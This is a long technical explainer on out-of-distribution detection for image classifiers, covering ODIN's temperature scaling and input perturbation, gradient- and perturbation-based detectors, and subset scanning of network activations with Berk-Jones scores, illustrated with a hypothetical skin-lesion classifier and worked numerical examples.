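The classifier still bases its diagnosis on the original photograph. ODIN needs a second pass through the network and a gradient computation, so it takes at least twice as much computation per photograph as the softmax detector.

Liang and colleagues usually chose $T = 1000$, which flattens the probabilities almost completely. The mole photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 1 has a softmax score of 0.84 at $T = 1$ but 0.33389 at $T = 1000$, barely above the minimum of one third. The flattened score is useless as an estimate of the probability that the classification is correct, but the detector only has to rank inputs.

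### What kind of perturbation this is

The signed-gradient step comes from a method for making adversarial inputs that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015. ODIN reverses the step to raise the probability of whichever class the network already ranks highest, so it needs no label. If the skin classifier wrongly labels a bicycle "mole", the step still makes "mole" more probable.

Random noise of the same size would have a much smaller effect, because the changes it causes mostly cancel. Suppose all 3,072 numbers in a photograph have gradients of equal size. The signed step then changes $\log S$ by 3,072 times the effect of a single number, while random signs typically change it by only $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times that effect.

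Some later detectors change activations inside the network instead of changing the photograph. This bypasses the earlier layers, so it doesn't measure how they respond to different pixels.

### Why a high temperature helps

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_{\hat y}/T}$ leaves only the gaps between the top logit and each logit:

$$S(x;T) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i} e^{-(f_{\hat y}(x)-f_i(x))/T}}$$

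At a high temperature the exponents are tiny, and $e^{-a}$ is close to $1 - a + a^2/2$. Let $U_1$ be the average gap between the top logit and the other $N-1$ logits, and $U_2$ the average squared gap. Then

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{N-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

The score rises with $U_1$ and falls with $U_2$, but $U_2$ matters less as $T$ grows. Liang and colleagues found that $U_1$ tends to be larger for normal pictures, which helps detection. But among pictures with the same $U_1$, normal ones tend to have a larger $U_2$, which hurts detection. In their example, a picture of a dog had a "cat" logit close to its "dog" logit and far lower logits for vehicles, so the gaps varied a lot. An anomalous picture also had one high logit, but its other logits were close together.

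Two invented photographs, one of a mole and one of a bicycle, illustrate the effect. The mole looks somewhat like a melanoma and nothing like a keratosis, while the bicycle looks equally unlike both.

| Photograph | Logits | Average gap $U_1$ | Score at $T=1$ | Score at $T=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 6, 4.2, 0 | 3.9 | 0.856 | 0.33420 |
| Bicycle | 4, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.859 | 0.33389 |

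At $T=1$ the bicycle looks slightly more normal than the mole, because the exponentials give most of the weight to the mole's closest competitor, melanoma. At $T=1000$ every competitor counts about equally and the order reverses.

Liang and colleagues also prove that, as $T$ grows without the input step, the detection error approaches a constant that depends on $U_1$. In their experiments, the benefit of raising $T$ diminished above about 100. A developer who wanted only the temperature scaling half of ODIN could therefore drop the exponentials and rank inputs by the average gap.

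### Why the input step helps

For a small $\varepsilon$, the change in $\log S$ is approximately the sum of the changes caused by the individual numbers in the input. Each number moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, so it contributes $\varepsilon$ times the absolute value of its gradient:

$$\log S(\tilde x;T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\|_1$$

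The last factor, the 1-norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Two inputs with the same confidence therefore get different scores if their gradients differ in size.

Suppose a picture of a mole and a picture of a bicycle have three numbers each, and both have a softmax score of 0.80 (at $T=1$, to keep the numbers readable). The gradient of the log score is (6, −3, 1) for the mole, with a 1-norm of 10, and (1, −0.5, 0.5) for the bicycle, with a 1-norm of 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, both pictures change by (+0.01, −0.01, +0.01). The log score rises by 0.10 for the mole and 0.02 for the bicycle, so the scores become $0.80\,e^{0.10} = 0.88$ and $0.80\,e^{0.02} = 0.82$. A threshold of 0.85 now separates the two pictures, which had equal scores before the step.

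Liang and colleagues measured the 1-norm of the gradient on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found it larger for normal pictures than for most kinds of anomalous ones, including among pictures with the same softmax score. This is an empirical result and doesn't follow from the formula. The approximation breaks down when $\varepsilon$ is too large, and detection then gets worse.

At a high temperature, the score depends almost only on $U_1$, and the step raises $U_1$ as fast as possible, so ODIN ranks inputs roughly by $U_1(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x U_1(x)\|_1$. An input looks normal if its top logit is well ahead of the others, or if small changes to the input would quickly put it further ahead.

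### Which inputs have larger gradients

Later papers disagree on this point, partly because they measure different gradients. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, which leaves the input unchanged and scores it by the size of a gradient. GradNorm measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from equal (their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution) and takes the gradient of that quantity with respect to the last layer's weights. Normal inputs have larger gradients than anomalous ones.

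The formula explains why. With features $h_1, \dots, h_m$ going into the last layer, $C$ classes with probabilities $p_j$, and $T=1$, the 1-norm of the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{m} |h_k|\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^{C} |1 - C p_j|\right)$$

The first sum measures the overall size of the features. The second is zero when all classes are equally probable and grows as the classifier becomes more confident. It is about 3.1 for the mole photograph with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The product of the two sums detected anomalies better than either sum alone.

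The pattern reverses if the gradient comes from the loss for the predicted class instead. The second factor then becomes $2(1 - p_{\hat y})$, which shrinks as confidence grows. It is 0.31 for the mole photograph and 1.33 for an input with equal probabilities. When Huang and colleagues tried this version, normal pictures had smaller gradients, as expected, but the sizes overlapped heavily with those for anomalous pictures. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes GradNorm as the gradient of the loss for the predicted class with respect to the input, and as larger for anomalous inputs. The original GradNorm instead takes the gradient with respect to the weights, uses every class in the loss, and gives larger gradients for normal inputs.

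ODIN's gradient is for the predicted class, yet it is larger for normal pictures, probably because of the temperature. At $T=1$ the gradient contains a factor that shrinks toward zero as the top probability approaches 1, so confident normal pictures can have small gradients. At $T=1000$ all the probabilities are close to $1/N$ and this factor is nearly the same for every input, so differences in the gradient depend mainly on how steeply the logits change with the pixels.

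Curvature, which describes how quickly a slope changes, gives yet another ordering of normal and anomalous inputs. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature in any direction averaged 203 for normal data, 1,228 for near-OOD data and 3,417 for far-OOD data. This doesn't contradict ODIN, because the steepness of a slope doesn't determine how sharply it bends. But it means that we can't judge a general claim such as "networks are more sensitive to anomalous inputs" until we know which quantity it refers to.

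In its own tests on a network trained on ImageNet, GradNorm had an average false-positive rate of 54.7% over four sets of anomalous pictures, compared with 71.0% for the energy score, 73.0% for ODIN and 77.0% for the softmax score. It was less reliable elsewhere. On a CIFAR-10 network tested with photographs of places, its false-positive rate was 57.9%, compared with 45.9% for ODIN. Tripling the width of one ImageNet network raised GradNorm's average rate from 55.8% to 66.2%.

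In the ImageNet comparison, Huang and colleagues turned off ODIN's input perturbation by setting $\varepsilon$ to zero, because they found that it brought no further improvement. This is a bad sign for the perturbation, since ImageNet, with its larger pictures and thousand classes, is closer to practical use than CIFAR-10.

### ODIN's original results

In 2017, ODIN performed much better than the softmax detector. Liang and colleagues tested it on two standard network designs, DenseNet and Wide ResNet. The anomalous pictures included random noise and pictures from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, which they cropped or shrank to 32 by 32 pixels.

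| Network and training data | Anomalous inputs | False-positive rate, softmax | False-positive rate, ODIN | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 0.953 | 0.991 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% | 0.929 | 0.942 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% | 0.830 | 0.971 |
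| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% | 0.704 | 0.907 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% | 0.818 | 0.996 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% | 0.890 | 0.898 |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% | 0.766 | 0.778 |

ODIN became known for the result in the first row. Its performance depends heavily on the network design, though, since with the Wide ResNet in the second row it still accepted almost a quarter of the same pictures.

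Most of the improvement in the first row seems to come from the temperature. When Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on cropped scene pictures from another collection, LSUN, the best settings were $T = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, meaning no input step. They also tested each dataset's settings on all the other datasets. With the LSUN settings, the false-positive rate on cropped TinyImageNet was 6.6%, and adding a step of 0.0014 lowered it only to 4.3%. The step mattered more for shrunken TinyImageNet, where the temperature lowered the rate from 40.7% to 14.9% and the step halved it to 7.5%. On cropped LSUN, the step raised the rate from 8.1% to 13.8%.

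The last row of the table shows ODIN's main weakness. The 20 held-out classes come from the same collection as the 80 training classes and look much like them. A picture of a red pepper (held out) gave logits very similar to those of an apple (trained). The best settings were $T=1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0002$, so tuning left ODIN with no temperature scaling and almost no perturbation. For the skin classifier, an unknown disease photographed with the usual camera is closer to this case than to cropped pictures from another dataset.

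### Choosing the temperature and the step size

The original results depend on tuning the method on the same kind of anomaly it was then tested on. For each anomalous dataset, Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 step sizes from 0 to 0.004 on images they had set aside, and kept the combination with the lowest false-positive rate.

Liang and colleagues say that the choice of tuning data appears unimportant. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, tuning on pure noise gave the same 4.3% false-positive rate on cropped TinyImageNet as tuning on TinyImageNet, which is useful because anyone can generate noise. Cropped LSUN is an exception, since settings tuned on it roughly doubled the false-positive rates on several other datasets. Good settings also differ between networks. The best step size for most datasets was 0.0014 on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet but ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038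 on the CIFAR-100 one, where $T=1$ worked best on the noise datasets instead of 1000.

Hsu and colleagues proposed a way to choose the settings from normal data alone. They fix $T$ at 1000 and pick the step size that gives normal validation pictures the highest total score after the step:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{val}}} S(\tilde x)$$

The search covers only six values (0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08). Because the grid is coarse and the best value may be lower than the one found, the suggested rule is to halve the result. If the total score peaks at 0.02, for example, the detector uses 0.01. This rule requires no anomalies or class labels.

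The method relies on the earlier observation that normal scores rise more than anomalous ones, but it checks only that normal scores rise. It also can't produce a step of zero, which worked best for cropped LSUN pictures.

Hsu and colleagues compared ODIN under this rule with tuned results copied from the 2018 paper on the Mahalanobis score, which used the same DenseNet design. The table gives the share of anomalous pictures each detector rejected when it accepted 95% of normal ones, so higher is better.

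| Training data | Anomalous inputs | Softmax | ODIN without anomalies | ODIN tuned on anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 40.5% | 48.7% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 47.4% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunk | 56.3% | 59.2% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 18.9% | 35.3% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 22.3% | 59.4% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunk | 23.7% | 64.0% | 41.2% |

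For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the share rejected fell from 86.2% to 48.7%, so the false-positive rate rose from 13.8% to 51.3%. Without tuning on anomalies, ODIN was at most a few percentage points better than the softmax score on the three CIFAR-10 rows. It was slightly worse on the pair that made it famous, CIFAR-10 against cropped TinyImageNet, with a false-positive rate of 52.2% compared with 50.0% for the softmax score.

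In the last two rows, detection was worse with tuning. Tuning on the anomalies themselves shouldn't cause that, so other differences between the two sets of experiments probably contributed, and the gaps in the table don't measure the effect of tuning alone. Still, a clinic that can't collect anomalies in advance should expect results closer to the untuned CIFAR-10 figures than to the original ones.

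ODIN can also fail when an anomaly shares its background with the training data. Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, tested classifiers trained on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. The anomalies had familiar backgrounds but no familiar bird. At the threshold that accepted 95% of normal pictures, ODIN accepted every anomaly, while the softmax detector accepted 60.4%. ODIN still had the higher AUROC, 0.849 against 0.772, so this failure would not have been visible from the AUROC alone. Regmi proposes a variant, invariant-ODIN, inspired by the idea of disturbing mainly the pixels that matter for the class.

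### Perturbation detectors of 2025 and 2026

Some newer detectors still use ODIN's step. *VMF-GOS* (2026), designed for training sets where some classes have few examples, applies the step and then computes an energy score instead of a softmax score.

*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reverses the direction. Its detector, PRO, starts from an existing confidence score $g$ and searches near the input for the lowest value it can find:

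$$g^*(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} g(x+\delta)$$

The premise is that small changes to an input lower the network's confidence more easily when the input is anomalous. For example, a mole and an anomalous input such as a bicycle might both start with a score of 0.95. If small changes can lower the mole's score only to 0.93 but the bicycle's to 0.70, the lowered scores distinguish them.

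This premise conflicts with ODIN's, at least for very small steps. A step down lowers $\log S$ by the same amount that a step up raises it, $\varepsilon$ times the 1-norm of its gradient. If normal inputs have larger gradients, they should also lose more confidence. Both observations can hold if they concern different scores. An ordinary softmax score is nearly flat close to 1, so when a normal image has a score in that region, a small step in either direction barely changes it. A temperature of 1000 removes the flat region. A developer therefore has to choose the score before choosing the direction of the step, and larger steps may behave differently.

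Other recent detectors perturb the network's internal features. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, observed that the gradient directions that strengthen the predicted class stay fairly consistent around a normal input but conflict around an anomalous one. Their detector uses the gradients to alter the features and estimates the new logits with a first-order approximation, which avoids ODIN's second pass through the network. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026), which works with medical images, shifts the internal representation along a direction associated with the predicted class and flags the image if that class's logit changes too much. One test uses a classifier trained on retinal scans of healthy eyes and eyes with one disease, and treats scans of two other diseases as anomalies. ODIN handled this kind of semantic shift poorly.

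The method in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) finds the directions in which normal features vary most, randomly perturbs only the part of the feature vector outside those directions, and uses the distance the vector moves as the anomaly score. The paper reports an AUROC of 1.00 and a false-positive rate of 0% on a collection of skin-disease pictures.

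Much of the signal may already be there before any perturbation, because the distance depends only on the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions. The reported AUROC without the perturbation was 0.998, but the paper also gives a false-positive rate of 42.0% without it, and the two numbers are incompatible under the usual definitions. If a detector still accepts 42% of anomalies when it accepts 95% of normal inputs, its AUROC can be at most $1 - 0.42 \times 0.05 = 0.979$. It is therefore unclear how much the perturbation improves detection. Another reason for caution is that a related detector, which randomly switches off parts of a network and measures how its representation shifts, performed poorly in the audit *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026).

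A developer can also perturb the input and observe how the activations inside the network change. *AdaSCALE* (2025) selects a small share of the pixels based on a measure of their influence on the prediction, changes them slightly and compares the activations before and after. In a network trained on ImageNet, the strongest activations shifted more for anomalous pictures than for normal ones.

Some evidence suggests that internal responses carry more information than the output does. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a score for how stable the classifier's output stays under small changes to the input, using adversarial images from an attacker who ignored the detector as the anomalies. The distance the feature vector moved under the same changes gave an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94. At the stronger reported attack strength, the stability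 score had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.88 for the Mahalanobis score, which used no perturbation in this comparison.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) applies the idea to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, so its detector needs no classifier or labels. The older approach adds noise to a test picture, has the model remove it and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. This score can fail in the same way as likelihood, because simple pictures are easy to reconstruct even if the model has never seen anything like them.

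DUO therefore adds a sensitivity score. It nudges the noisy picture by a small amount $\delta$ in a random direction $v_j$, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compares the activations $\phi$ at one layer:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi(x + \delta v_j) - \phi(x - \delta v_j)}{2\delta}$$

After repeating this for several directions, the detector adds up the strongest patterns of response. A stronger response indicates a more anomalous picture. The detector then uses normal data to put the sensitivity and the reconstruction error on a common scale, and takes their weighted average as the final score.

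Unlike the original ODIN, DUO needs no real anomalies for tuning. Javid and colleagues rotate and flip normal pictures to create stand-ins for anomalies, and choose the layer whose sensitivity best separates the stand-ins from the originals. They keep the noise levels at which the scores of normal pictures vary least, and also use normal data to set the weight of the average. In their main benchmark, DUO's average AUROC was about 6 percentage points higher than the strongest competing detector's, and DUO ran more than 30 times faster.

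## Scoring an input by its most anomalous set of activations

Subset scanning searches for the group of nodes whose activations deviate most from normal and uses that group's score as the input's anomaly score. Unlike ODIN, it leaves the input unchanged.

### Origins in disease surveillance

The method comes from disease surveillance. A health agency compares the number of cases in each place with the number it expects, scores many groups of places and investigates the group with the highest score. That highest score is a scan statistic. *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Neill, 2012) gives the example of a 20% rise in fever cases at three hospitals. Checking each hospital separately can miss such an outbreak, and so can checking the city's total.

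Suppose a city has 20 hospitals that each expect 100 cases a day, and an outbreak raises the count at three of them to 120 each. The standard deviation of such a count is normally about the square root of its expected value, which is 10 for one hospital. A count of 120 is therefore two standard deviations above expected, but at least one of 20 hospitals reaches that level by chance on more than a third of normal days. The city's total of 2,060 is only 1.3 standard deviations above the expected 2,000. The three hospitals together have 360 cases instead of the expected 300, which is 3.5 standard deviations above expected.

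One of Neill's scores compares a group's actual number of cases $C$ with the expected number $B$. It equals $C \ln(C/B) + B - C$ if $C$ is larger than $B$, and zero otherwise. One of the three hospitals alone scores 1.9, the whole city 0.9 and the three together 5.6, so a search over groups would pick out the right hospitals.

*Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection* (McFowland, Speakman and Neill, 2013) extended the method to records of any kind, such as customs declarations. In one example, smugglers hollow out pineapples and fill them with drugs, which makes several shipments from the same country slightly too heavy. The score uses p-values instead of counts, so the data don't have to follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve.

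This is useful for neural networks, whose activations rarely follow a simple distribution. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*, Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2020) describe the activations within a layer as highly skewed and sometimes two-peaked. They scanned autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input, for signs of adversarial images. As with the hospitals, an anomalous photograph might raise the activations at 15 of a layer's 100 nodes, each by an unremarkable amount, and barely change the layer's average.

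### A p-value for each node

The detector first needs a background set of $M$ normal inputs. For each node $j$, it counts how many of them produced an activation at least as large as the new input's, and computes

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{background activations at node } j \ge \text{new activation}\}}{M+1}$$

A low p-value means the activation is unusually high. The added ones count the new input as a member of the background set, which keeps the p-value above zero. If the new input comes from the same source as the background set, its activation is equally likely to have any rank among the $M+1$ values, so its p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, apart from rounding and ties.

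Speakman, Sridharan and colleagues give a small example in *Subset Scanning Over Neural Network Activations* (2018). A node's background activations are −1, −1, 0.2 and 0.75, and the new input's activation is 0.8. No background activation is that large, so the p-value is 1/5.

The full result for the example is a range from 0 to 1/5. McFowland and colleagues introduced such ranges to deal with ties. The lower end counts only the background values that are strictly more extreme, and the upper end also counts ties and the new input itself. A new activation of 0.5 would have a range of 1/5 to 2/5, while one of −1, which ties with two background values, would have a range of 2/5 to 1. Cintas and colleagues simplify the method by keeping only the upper end.

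A p-value depends only on rank, so an activation of 80 would get the same p-value of 1/5 as one of 0.8. The size of the background set also limits how low a p-value can be. Cintas and colleagues used 7,000 background images, so their lowest possible p-value was 1/7,001, or about 0.00014. A clinic with 499 background photographs could not get a p-value below 0.002.

The p-values also depend on the background set staying representative of normal inputs. If the clinic bought a new camera after collecting that set, photographs of ordinary moles could produce low p-values too.

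### The Berk-Jones score

The detector then scores a group of nodes $S$. It counts a node as significant if its p-value is at most a chosen threshold $\alpha$. Let $N$ be the number of nodes in $S$ and $N_\alpha$ the number of significant ones. For a normal input, each node has a probability of about $\alpha$ of being significant, so the expected number is $\alpha N$. Scores that compare $N_\alpha$ with this expectation are called nonparametric scan statistics.

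The most common one is the Berk-Jones score:

$$F_\alpha(S) = N \cdot \text{KL}\!\left(\frac{N_\alpha}{N}, \alpha\right), \qquad \text{KL}(a,b) = a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The score is zero if the share of significant nodes is no larger than $\alpha$. Suppose six of the 20 nodes in a group have p-values of at most 0.05, although only one would be expected. The score is then $20 \times \text{KL}(0.3, 0.05) \approx 6.5$.

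McFowland, Somanchi and Neill (2018), in *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, derive the score by comparing two explanations of the data. Under the first, each node is significant with probability $\alpha$, as in normal data. Under the second, each node is significant with the probability that best fits the group, here 0.3. The Berk-Jones score is the logarithm of the observed count's probability under the second explanation divided by its probability under the first. A score of 6.5 means six significant nodes out of 20 are about 650 times as probable under the second explanation.

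The right threshold depends on the anomaly. A low $\alpha$ suits a few extreme activations, and a higher one suits many that are slightly too high. The scan therefore tries all thresholds up to a cap $\alpha_{\max}$ and keeps the highest score:

$$F(S) = \max_{\alpha \le \alpha_{\max}} F_\alpha(S)$$

### Replacing the search with a sort

The skin classifier's first layer has 100 nodes, which form $2^{100}$ subsets, or about $10^{30}$. No computer could score them all, but for some scores it doesn't have to. Neill defined the linear-time subset scanning (LTSS) property, which a score has if the items can be ranked so that

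$$\max_{S} F(S) = \max_{k=1,\dots,J} F(\{R_{(1)}, \dots, R_{(k)}\})$$

where $J$ is the number of items and $R_{(1)}, \dots, R_{(k)}$ are the top $k$ in the ranking. The best subset always consists of the top $k$ items for some $k$, so only $J$ subsets need scoring instead of $2^J$. For disease counts, the ranking uses the ratio of actual to expected cases. Neill applied this to emergency visits in 97 zip codes of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. An exhaustive search would have taken more than $10^{20}$ years for each day of data, while the search by ranking took about 0.04 seconds.

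McFowland, Speakman and Neill proved that nonparametric scan statistics have the property for any fixed $\alpha$. Among groups of the same size, the score depends only on the number of significant nodes. Replacing a node that isn't significant with one that is can only raise the score, so the best group of each size should be filled with significant nodes first. They also showed that the scan needs to try only a limited set of thresholds. When each node has a single p-value, these are the observed p-values and the cap on $\alpha$, because raising $\alpha$ from one observed p-value toward the next adds no significant nodes but makes the existing ones less surprising.

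For a single input the score becomes much simpler. At a fixed $\alpha$, adding a significant node to a group that contains only significant nodes raises the score by $\ln(1/\alpha)$, and adding any other node lowers it. The best group therefore contains every significant node and no others. Its share of significant nodes is 1, and $\text{KL}(1,\alpha) = \ln(1/\alpha)$, so a group of $k$ nodes scores $k \ln(1/\alpha)$. This is largest when $\alpha$ is as low as possible. The lowest threshold that still includes the $k$ smallest p-values is the $k$-th smallest itself, $p_{(k)}$. The input's anomaly score is therefore

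$$F^* = \max_{k} \; k \ln \frac{1}{p_{(k)}}$$

over all $k$ for which $p_{(k)}$ does not exceed the cap. The whole method has four steps:

1. The developer runs $M$ normal inputs through the network and stores the activation of every node in the chosen layer.
2. The network processes the new input, and the detector computes one p-value per node.
3. The detector discards p-values above the cap and sorts the rest from lowest to highest.
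4. For each $k$, the detector computes $k \ln(1/p_{(k)})$. The highest value is the anomaly score, and the $k$ nodes that produced it are the most anomalous group.

Suppose a layer has six nodes with p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90.

| $k$ | $p_{(k)}$ | $k \ln(1/p_{(k)})$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.6 |
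| 6 | 0.90 | 0.6 |

The best group is the first three nodes, with a score of 10.5. Six independent p-values from a normal input would reach this score less than 0.2% of the time.

The two simpler checks would miss this input at the usual 5% level. The average p-value is 0.33, and six normal nodes have an average that low about 7% of the time. A node-by-node check has to allow for six chances of a false alarm, so it requires a p-value below 0.05/6 = 0.0083, but the lowest here is 0.01.

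McFowland, Speakman and Neill also tried Higher Criticism, a nonparametric score that divides the surplus of significant nodes by its standard deviation. For a single input it becomes $\sqrt{k(1-p_{(k)})/p_{(k)}}$. In the example it gives 9.95 for one node, 9.90 for two and 9.85 for three, so a scan using it would select only the first node. In their tests, Berk-Jones did better than Higher Criticism on some tasks.

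If the scan covers several inputs at once, each node has several p-values, and the search must choose inputs as well as nodes.

### What a normal input scores

A normal input also has some low p-values, and the scan selects the nodes that have them. Suppose the layer has $J$ nodes whose p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The $k$-th smallest is then about $k/J$. With $x = k/J$ for the share of nodes in the group, the score is approximately

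$$k \ln\frac{J}{k} = J \, x \ln\frac{1}{x}$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to $x$ is $J(\ln(1/x) - 1)$, so the score is largest at $x = 1/e \approx 0.37$, where it equals $J/e$. Without a cap on $\alpha$, a normal input therefore scores about $0.37J$, and its "most anomalous" group contains about 37% of the nodes. For a layer of 1,000 nodes, the score is about 368.

This score is flawed because extreme activations hardly affect it. The best $\alpha$ is about 0.37, where $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 1, so the score is roughly the number of nodes with p-values below 0.37. A node with a p-value of 0.001 adds no more to that number than one with a p-value of 0.3. High scores for normal inputs aren't a problem in themselves, because the developer sets the detection threshold from those scores.

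Suppose an anomalous input gives 20 of the 1,000 nodes a p-value of 0.001 and leaves the rest normal. These 20 nodes score only $20 \ln 1000 \approx 138$ by themselves, much less than the 368 of a normal input. The scan therefore still selects a group of about 360 nodes, with a score of about 381. Normal scores have a standard deviation of about 15, so an increase of 13 is easy to miss. Even if the detector flagged the input, most of the nodes in the group would be unrelated to the anomaly.

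An uncapped scan is better at detecting slight changes across the whole layer. If the share of nodes with p-values below 0.37 rose from 37% to 42%, the score would rise by about 52, or more than three standard deviations. But an average over all the nodes would also detect such a change, and scanning was meant to find changes that an average would miss.

Neill's experiments with disease data showed a similar weakness. He added 2,000 simulated outbreaks to real hospital records and set each method to give one false alarm a month. Searching over all subsets of zip codes took an average of 10.25 days to detect an outbreak and found 70.8% of them. The older method, which searches only circular areas, took 9.43 days and found 79.3%. Searching over subsets of neighboring zip codes took about 7.6 days with well-chosen settings and found more than 90%. Neill used a different score, so the calculation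 above doesn't apply directly, but in both cases an unrestricted search checks so many subsets that normal data can too easily score highly by chance.

Wang, Neill and Chen (2022), in *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, found the same problem with the Berk-Jones score in graphs, where the scan considers only connected groups of nodes. In one test, they took a graph of 7,066 nodes and made 75 nodes in a connected group of 100 significant at 0.01. This group scored 289, but the scan chose a group of about 900 nodes that scored about 1,100 at $\alpha = 0.09$, the highest threshold they allowed. Only 8% of the nodes in that group belonged to the true anomaly.

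### Capping the threshold or scanning one layer

A cap on $\alpha$ prevents the scan from scoring an input on hundreds of ordinary nodes. A normal input's expected score rises with $\alpha$ until $\alpha$ reaches 0.37, so under a lower cap its best threshold is usually close to the cap and its score is about $J \alpha_{\max} \ln(1/\alpha_{\max})$. The table uses the same layer of 1,000 independent nodes and the same 20 anomalous ones. The figures are approximate because they assume that the number of normal nodes below each threshold equals its expected value.

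| Cap on α | Normal score | Standard deviation | Score with 20 anomalous nodes | Increase in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 15 | 381 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 150 | 21 | 207 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 46 | 14 | 145 | 6.8 |

With a cap of 0.01, the best group consists almost entirely of the 20 anomalous nodes. But both caps are too low for the scan to detect an input that produces many p-values between 0.1 and 0.3 and no unusually low ones. McFowland, Speakman and Neill recommend a lower cap when the developer expects individual values to be more extreme, which requires guessing about anomalies that nobody has seen yet.

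McFowland, Somanchi and Neill also set a lower limit on $\alpha$. This probably makes little difference for a single input scored with Berk-Jones, because no p-value can be below $1/(M+1)$ anyway.

Another option is to scan one layer at a time, which reduces the number of normal nodes scored together with the anomalous ones. Suppose the 1,000 nodes belong to ten layers of 100. A normal layer scores about 37, with a standard deviation of about 5. If all 20 anomalous nodes are in the same layer, that layer scores at least 138 even without a cap. If each layer has two of them, each layer's score rises by only about 1.3, and scanning layers separately doesn't help. Cintas and colleagues scanned each layer of their autoencoders separately and found that detection differed greatly between layers.

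Wang and colleagues correct the score by comparing a group's share of significant nodes with the share expected in the best group of the same size when there is no anomaly, rather than with $\alpha$. They estimate this expected share by giving every node a random p-value and running the search, repeating the process 200 times. In the example above, the best group of 900 nodes is expected to have 69.9% significant nodes by chance. The group chosen by the original scan had 74.4%, so its score fell from about 1,100 to 4.5. The corrected scan chose a group of 202 nodes that contained most of the true anomaly.

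For a single layer with independent nodes and no connections to consider, their correction would change the score from $k \ln(1/p_{(k)})$ to approximately

$$k \ln \frac{k}{J p_{(k)}}$$

whenever $k$ is larger than $J p_{(k)}$, the number of nodes one would expect to have p-values that low. A normal input has $p_{(k)} \approx k/J$, so the fraction is close to 1 and the score is close to zero. The 20 anomalous nodes would score $20 \ln 20 \approx 60$, because only one p-value of 0.001 or less is expected among 1,000 nodes.

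Across five graphs with artificial anomalies, the corrected method had an average F-score of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for the best existing method. The F-score combines the share of anomalous nodes found with the share of reported nodes that are anomalous. The same search without the correction scored below 0.45, so the correction seems to account for the improvement. However, Wang and colleagues tested the method on graphs, not on neural network activations.

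### Correlated nodes

The calculations so far assume that p-values are independent, which is unrealistic for a neural network. In an image network, for example, neighboring nodes often apply the same weights to overlapping parts of the picture, so their activations tend to be high together.

McFowland, Speakman and Neill show that the expected number of significant p-values is $\alpha N$ whether or not the p-values are independent. But correlation changes how much this number varies from one normal input to the next. In the extreme case where 1,000 nodes always have the same p-value $p$, the uncapped score is $1{,}000 \ln(1/p)$. Normal inputs score 1,000 on average, and one in 20 scores above about 3,000. If the nodes were independent, one in 20 would score above about 393. Real layers lie between these extremes.

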